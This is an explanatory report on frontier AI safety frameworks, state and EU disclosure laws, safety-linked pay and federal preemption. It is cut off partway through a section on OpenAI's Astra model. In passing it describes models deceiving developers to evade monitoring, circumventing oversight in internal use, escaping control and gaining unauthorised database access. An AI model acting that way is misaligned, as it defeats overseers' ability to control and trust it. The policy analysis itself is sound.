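# Disclosure of Safety Frameworks and Safety-Linked Pay by Frontier AI Developers

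## Why AI developers are asked to publish risk policies and pay incentives

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several have published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. California has legally required the largest developers to publish such policies since 1 January 2026. Some people also want the companies to disclose how they pay the staff who make safety decisions, particularly whether those staff earn less if they are cautious.

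### Basic terms

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law places heavier duties on these large developers.

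A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, while the California statute uses the term "frontier AI framework". California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased outputs or lost jobs.

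Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one called High. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI then must not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A further threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework,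 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A baseline risk policy is the minimum set of rules on severe risk that a developer applies to all its frontier models, including those that have not reached a threshold. The phrase is not among SB 53's definitions or in the main international commitments, but the idea is familiar. For example, a company might have testers attack every model before release to find out what harm it can be made to do (red-teaming), and guard the weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy) of every unreleased model.

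A transparency report, often called a system card or model card, is narrower than a framework because it covers only one model. The developer publishes it when releasing that model. In California, a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, so readers can compare the general policy with how the company applied it to a particular model.

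### The information gap

The developer runs the tests, sees the results before anyone else and knows which safeguards are in place. It may also use a model internally before the public hears of it. Customers and governments mostly see the finished product and whatever the developer chooses to publish about it. The developer earns money from releasing models, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

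*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the argument that regulation works badly when an industry with a product to promote also holds private knowledge of the product's risks. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required some transparency about safety practices. The report was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. To show the size of the information gap in AI, it cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% on risks and 31% on the measures taken against them. Those figures predate the new laws, and they measure how much companies published rather than how safe their models were.

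Bommasani and colleagues' main historical comparison is tobacco. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm. But the companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty and lobbied against strong warnings. As a result, the first American rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence, and in a 1998 settlement the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues describe similar conduct in the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

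These cases may not carry over fully to AI. The paper does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. The cases are also stronger evidence of the harm from concealment than of the benefits of publication. Independent scientists had published the link between smoking and cancer long before the tobacco industry gave way, yet the companies still sustained public doubt. The paper reasonably concludes that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

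### Informing, committing and testing

Disclosure can inform outsiders, commit a company to what it has published, and give reviewers something to test. A document may do one of these well and the others badly, so it helps to consider them separately.

Disclosure is useful to businesses and governments as well as the public. A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know which safeguards the model already has and which the company must add itself. Bommasani and colleagues write that governments can use the information to buy AI systems with proper diligence, decide whether further rules are necessary, and direct scarce enforcement staff to the developers that most need attention. A plain and honest description is enough for these purposes, even if it contains no promises.

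Publishing a risk policy helps commit a company to following it. A private policy can lapse without anyone outside noticing, but journalists, customers and employees can compare a public one with what the company does. The commitment is still weak if no law requires the company to keep it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company may release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and that many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who exposed the breach might therefore have no protection. SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

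An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework only if the framework is precise. A statement that the company takes biological risk seriously gives the auditor nothing to check. If the framework names a capability, an evaluation and a safeguard, the auditor can ask whether the company ran the evaluation, what the result was and whether the safeguard was working on the day of release. A precise framework can still commit the company to little. The December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a framework from Elon Musk's company xAI that has quantitative thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". An auditor could test a model against the thresholds, but the word "may" leaves xAI largely free to decide what to do about the result.

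### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The California Report proposes a "trust but verify" approach to the information gap between AI developers and government agencies. Because developers understand their models better than any agency does, Bommasani and colleagues would let them design their own risk practices and require them to publish what they do and why. Developers also have a commercial interest in the outcome, so they should not be the only judges of their own claims. Bommasani and colleagues would therefore protect employees who report problems, collect reports of incidents after release, and have independent evaluators test the models. In their view, independent evaluators are far more numerous than any company's own team, have a wider range of backgrounds, and are free of commercial ties to the developer.

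They also expect disclosure to make firms compete on safety. If every developer must publish its practices and someone verifies them, a company with weak practices will stand out. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it, and it assumes that customers, investors or regulators will punish such a company.

Some scholars fear that disclosure will become "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments should set clear standards for what companies publish and plan in advance how to use it. Other critics worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues answer that the field is so immature that companies could disclose much more with little extra work or competitive harm, since they already produce most of the information for internal use and their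 rivals already know a good part of it. That seems right for general descriptions of risk and policy but less convincing for the details of particular safeguards, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that some material should go only to a government agency or an approved auditor.

The same reasoning now guides how SB 53 is put into practice. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present the law as a way to gather evidence while knowledge is still poor. They argue that a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts too early, or leave the public exposed if it waits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

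### From voluntary policies to law

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Publication was voluntary then, and each company decided what to include.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

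The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes more than a promise to publish. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep a model within them. If a model reached a threshold, they would continue only if they judged that the remaining risk stayed below it. If no safeguard was good enough, they would not develop or deploy the model.

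Other promises apply regardless of a model's capabilities, and these come closest to a baseline risk policy. They include internal and external red-teaming, protecting unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and insiders, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. To support accountability, the companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to publicly explain any change in their approach. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they still agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

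The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with no inspector and no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, welcomed the commitments in the UK government announcement but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and several of the original sixteen were not among them.

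In July 2025 the European Union issued its Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, which made California the first American state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). In the findings that open the AGORA text, the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but explains that it acted because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

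### Where pay comes in

A framework sets out what staff should do, and pay affects whether they lose money by doing it. Suppose a test result comes back close to a threshold a week before a planned release, and a manager must recommend either going ahead or testing for another month. The framework may specify which tests she runs and who signs off, but whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is still a judgement. If her bonus depends on the release date, recommending a delay costs her money, and if she holds shares, she may also lose money from anything that lowers the company's value. At another company with the same framework, part of her bonus might depend on the quality of the safety work, and waiting would cost her less. Safety-linked pay, as in this second case, is salary, bonus or shares whose amount or release depends on a safety measure or judgement.

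An outsider who read only the two frameworks would think the companies were equal. If the companies published their bonus rules, the outsider could see the difference, and an auditor could compare the rules with actual payments. The companies would also find it harder to drop the rules quietly.

The treatment of outside evaluators offers a partial precedent for disclosing employees' incentives. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether a developer pays the people who test its models, because payment affects how far the results can be trusted. OpenAI's protocols for independent assessors who work inside the company cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). If money can bias an outside tester's judgement, it can presumably bias an employee's. This is an argument by analogy rather than a finding about AI companies.

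Existing commitments barely address safety-linked pay. At Seoul, the companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but made no promise about rewards for their own staff. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their frameworks. A developer could include its bonus rules in that description, but they are not on the list of required topics.

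## Which developers must publish a safety framework, and what it must contain

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. California's requirement began on 1 January 2026, New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begins on 1 January 2028. The European Union's rules apply to models trained with a tenth of the computing power that the state laws use as their threshold, but they emphasize publication less. Companies write their own frameworks under all of these rules, which mostly determine which companies need one and which subjects it must cover.

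### Who the laws cover

California requires a framework only from a large frontier developer, one that passes both the compute test (more than 10^26 operations) and the revenue test (more than $500 million). A company can pass the compute test before it finishes a model, because the definition in the AGORA text of SB 53 also counts the computing power it intends to use. The revenue test counts all gross revenue, including that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A small AI laboratory inside a large retail group would therefore pass the revenue test.

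Both tests are rough. A developer with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would fall below the revenue threshold, however capable its model. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger because a company with a more efficient method can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

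California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the legislature would have to adopt any change, and that the final bill dropped an earlier provision letting the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation.

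New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. In March 2026, the state replaced that test with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The amended act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses California's thresholds.

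New York and Illinois also have a filing requirement that makes it easier to tell which developers their laws cover. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file identifying the developer's owners and a contact for officials. New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed. California's SB 53 doesn't create such a list, so Californians may have to rely on a company's own disclosures to find out whether the law covers it.

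The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations and has no revenue test. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, explain that the Act's safety requirements bind every company that has trained a model with at least that much compute and deployed it in the EU. The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can grant a waiver. The EU can also designate a smaller model as covered if it poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

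### The ten matters in a California framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which may have several tiers;
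3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report;
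7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

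The items on thresholds, safeguards and review form a sequence. For example, if a company decides that a model becomes dangerous in biology once it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the framework should explain how the company chose that threshold and how it tests for it. It should also describe the safeguards the company adds if a model reaches the threshold, and how it decides whether they are good enough for release.

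Protection of weights, incident response, internal governance and control of internal use matter even for a model that has reached no threshold. Together they come close to a baseline risk policy. A critical safety incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

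Including internal use matters because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so rules about deployment alone would not cover a powerful model that only the developer's own staff use. A company might give such a model access to internal code and to the training of later models for months before any customer sees it.

SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to outside assessment, but does not require it to hire an assessor. CSIS found that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed.

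### How New York, Illinois and the EU compare

The three state lists are worded almost identically. The EU's requirements come from its Code of Practice, where Measure 1.1 covers what a framework contains and Measure 1.2 covers putting it into practice.

| Rules | Who needs a framework | What the framework must cover | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | How the company "approaches" the ten matters | 1 January 2026 |
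| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | How the company "handles" the same ten matters, "in detail" | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | How the company "approaches" the same ten matters | Framework from 1 January 2028; ownership statement from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, Measures 1.1 and 1.2 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act, normally those above 10^25 operations | Points that trigger evaluations; risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, with reasons; safeguards for each tier; forecasts of when models will pass further tiers; influence of outside bodies on decisions; who is responsible; how updates happen | August 2025 for signatories; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

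The main difference between the state frameworks is New York's phrase "in detail". Kodama and Chen take it to mean that a New York framework must be more detailed than a Californian one. The Act does not define how much detail is enough, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may also consider requiring companies to publish more, or to send it their frameworks directly.

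Illinois's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and a yearly independent audit start a year later. The statute gives no separate date for publishing a transparency report with each new model, so that requirement appears to start in 2027, though a table in the National Law Review puts it in 2028. If 2027 is correct, a large developer will have to summarise assessments made under its framework a year before Illinois requires it to have one. This should cause little trouble, because the company will already have a framework for California.

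The EU Code requires companies to explain more of their reasoning. A signatory must describe and justify its risk tiers and its criteria for accepting a risk. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, which gives officials some warning. None of the ten state items requires such a forecast.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points they have chosen, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market and keep monitoring it afterwards.

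The Code and the state definitions of catastrophic risk cover overlapping but different risks. Kodama and Chen report that the Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The state definitions omit harmful manipulation but include crimes such as murder, extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, which the Code does not list separately.

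### A voluntary code with binding duties behind it

Signing the EU Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accepted its safety and security chapter, while Meta declined to sign. But Article 55 of the AI Act applies to any of them that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU. It requires them to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

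A company that stays outside the Code has to show compliance by what the Act calls alternative adequate means. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies. Meta's refusal to join the Code therefore left its legal duties in place and may bring closer scrutiny.

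The Act does not itself require the company to publish a safety framework. Signatories of the Code give their framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European customer may therefore see less of a company's framework than a Californian customer does, even though the EU requires the framework to include more explanation.

### What the laws leave to the company

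California, New York and Illinois all require a developer to describe the thresholds it uses, but none specifies what those thresholds should be, which tests the company should run, or how much risk may remain when it releases a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring safety protocols and a shutdown capability before training began. New York's original RAISE Act would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the March 2026 amendment removed that prohibition.

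One reason to leave these choices to companies is that AI is changing quickly. A statute that named particular tests in 2025 might already be out of date. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical became documented. A company can rewrite a test within weeks, while a legislature may need a year or more. A rule written without the companies' expertise could also force them to spend money on tests that measure the wrong thing.

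CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law, so a requirement to publish may have been the strongest that could pass. That is a good reason for a legislator to vote for it, but it does not show that the requirement is strong enough.

The main objection is that a weak policy can comply. One company might add biological safeguards once a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen, while another might wait until a model can design a new pathogen and plan its production with no human help. Both would have addressed the required subjects, but the second could describe its threshold clearly, test for it honestly and follow its framework exactly without ever having to add a safeguard to the models it sells.

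The laws set some limits. A company cannot redefine catastrophic risk, because the statute defines it, and a threshold with no plausible connection to the statutory harms might not satisfy the requirement. The company also cannot make materially false statements about its compliance, and California can fine it for breaking its own framework. But the risk of a fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove ambitious promises, because each promise is one the company could break.

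Developers' expertise is a better reason to let them choose test methods than to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer probably knows best how to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. But it has no special knowledge of how much of that risk the public should bear, and it profits from accepting more.

Alternatively, developers could be required to publish their own frameworks and make them meet federal standards, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The government would examine the developers, and accredited private verifiers would check compliance and contribute what they learn to the next version of the standards. Regular revision would partly address the concern that rules go out of date. The plan would still depend on a government body being able to write good standards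 when most experts in the field work for the companies.

### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show how the tests work. Alder and Birch offer their models throughout the United States but not in Europe. The revenue figures are for the previous calendar year and include affiliates.

Alder is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois because it trained a model with 5×10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue. California already requires it to publish a framework covering the ten matters and to follow it. Each time Alder releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027 it needs a framework detailed enough for New York, and ownership statements on file in New York and Illinois. Illinois's framework requirement follows in 2028. Alder can probably use one document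 for all three states if it writes to New York's standard. If it began selling in the EU, it would come under the AI Act too.

Birch trained its model with 3×10^26 operations and had $300 million in revenue. The model is well above the compute threshold, so Birch is a frontier developer, but it is not a large one and does not have to publish a framework anywhere. In California, its transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but does not have to summarise any risk assessment. Birch must still report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

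Birch could become a large developer without training anything new. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2026, it would need a California framework in 2027. It would also need one if a company with more than $500 million in revenue had controlled it during the previous year. SB 53 gives a newly large developer no grace period to write the framework.

Cedar trained its model with 4×10^25 operations and sells it in the EU. This amount of compute is 40% of the American threshold, so none of the three state laws requires a framework or a transparency report from Cedar, whatever its revenue. But it is four times the EU threshold, so the AI Act requires Cedar to assess and reduce systemic risks unless the AI Office grants a waiver. If Cedar signs the Code, it must write a framework under Measure 1.1 and carry it out under Measure 1.2. If it doesn't sign, it must show in some other way that it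 meets its duties. Cedar does not automatically have to publish the full document in either case.

Further training would count towards SB 53's threshold. If Cedar used another 7×10^25 operations to improve the model, the total would reach 1.1×10^26, and Cedar would become a frontier developer. Its revenue would then determine whether it needed a framework in California.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but several proposals appeared in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for how the federal government should govern the most capable systems. In a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) notes that the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI the day before, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional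 leaders that week. According to CSIS, the order created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release.

The same week, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would put existing federal AI programmes into law and allow federal rules to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

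On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would apply only to developers training models above 10^26 operations, with duties that vary by company size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among the duties. The bill would therefore make California's central requirement, a safety framework, national and add the audits that California left out.

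Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. A safety framework is a way of disclosing risks, so the ban could cover a future state law modelled on SB 53. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with what she calls floor pre-emption, which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public.

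The state laws already defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York also let a company meet their incident-reporting requirements, but not their framework requirements, by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. Illinois lets a company comply with its whole Act by following an approved federal rule, but that rule must require independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's own.

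### The dispute over differing state rules

Opponents of state regulation argue that companies cannot reasonably follow different rules in every state. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made this case at a debate on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that states may define AI products differently, that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller businesses, and that some services might withdraw from a state. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, includes the RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state policies it considers harmful to innovation.

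CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-empting state AI laws with a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and a requirement that a handful of companies publish a safety policy can account for very little of it.

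The same problem affects counts of state bills. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), using a different database, found 219 signed into law, about 21% of active bills. It argued that the number of bills introduced greatly exaggerates what companies have to follow. This is fair, though 131 or 219 new laws in a year could still burden a business that has to follow many of them. Most of those laws do not concern safety frameworks.

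For frameworks, the objection is fairly weak at present. The three states use the same thresholds and list the same ten matters, and the revenue test exempts the smaller businesses Schruers worries about. The conflicts he described on the panel came from online safety laws, such as rules that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to perform them. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard" but adds that developers still need to plan for different agencies, whistleblower rules and audit requirements.

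The laws could diverge later. New York can add detail by regulation, and CSIS lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Michigan's would require outside evaluation. Floor pre-emption, in which federal law sets only a minimum, would not prevent divergence because states could still exceed that minimum. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). That might be hard if a law required faster incident reports but a less detailed framework.

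Supporters of state legislation reply that states acted because Congress did not. Before signing SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies a common standard without the public losing anything.

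Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, stands between the two camps. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. This would seem to make safety frameworks a federal matter. But he opposed a three-year block on state laws because, he said, three years is a very long time in AI. In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, had signed a letter opposing the block in the Great American AI Act.

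Fiefia had already seen that the federal government can influence state legislation without a statute. His bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Utah Senate after the White House told the majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

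Executive action has been less effective against laws that states have already passed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. EPIC replied that a president cannot cancel state laws. None of the administration's measures is a statute, and New York and Illinois finished their frontier AI laws in 2026.

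The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and they expect that states may move faster. New York's law takes effect two days before the next Congress first meets.

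## What the published frameworks say and how they score

A safety framework usually has six parts: a list of severe risks, capability thresholds, a schedule of evaluations, safeguards, security for model weights, and rules on who makes decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares how companies have written these parts, without scoring them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and the median was 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave its highest framework grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

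### The parts of a framework

Companies start by identifying the harms they want to prevent. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied monitor two to four of these risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI.

OpenAI and Meta also publish criteria for adding a risk to the list. For example, the harm must be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Such criteria tend to exclude slower harms. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in his Substack post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that OpenAI's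 earlier Critical threshold for persuasion had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

Companies use threat modelling to turn a harm into a capability threshold. They trace the steps by which someone could cause the harm and ask where a model would help. Meta describes a scenario in which an AI breaks into a well-defended corporate network and steals its secrets without human help, for much less than criminals charge for the same service. xAI lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold detailed help. Stelling and colleagues consider this list the best risk model in any of the frameworks.

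Evaluations then show how close a model is to the threshold. Because attackers will try hard to bring out what the model can do, testers must too, so they may give it extra tools or use a version trained not to refuse. Timing also matters, because staff may use a model long before its release. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months. The Korean company Naver tests every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical one, to warn that a model may cross the critical one before the next round of tests. But seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on whether they commit to a regular testing schedule.

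Some safeguards protect against misuse, for example by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious accounts. Others protect against the model itself, for instance by monitoring its actions and blocking unauthorised ones. Securing the weights supports both kinds, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

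Finally, someone must decide whether the model may go ahead. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make this decision. The companies scored much lower on assigning someone to challenge it. Eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's maker) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

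In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The evidence was still preliminary on 18 August, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had reached a firm conclusion based on tests it described in *Path to Astra*.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then used it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that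 let it run commands on the computer once the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

These results fit the zero-day condition well, but the examples in OpenAI's post come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement to conclude that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems. That conclusion went against its commercial interest.

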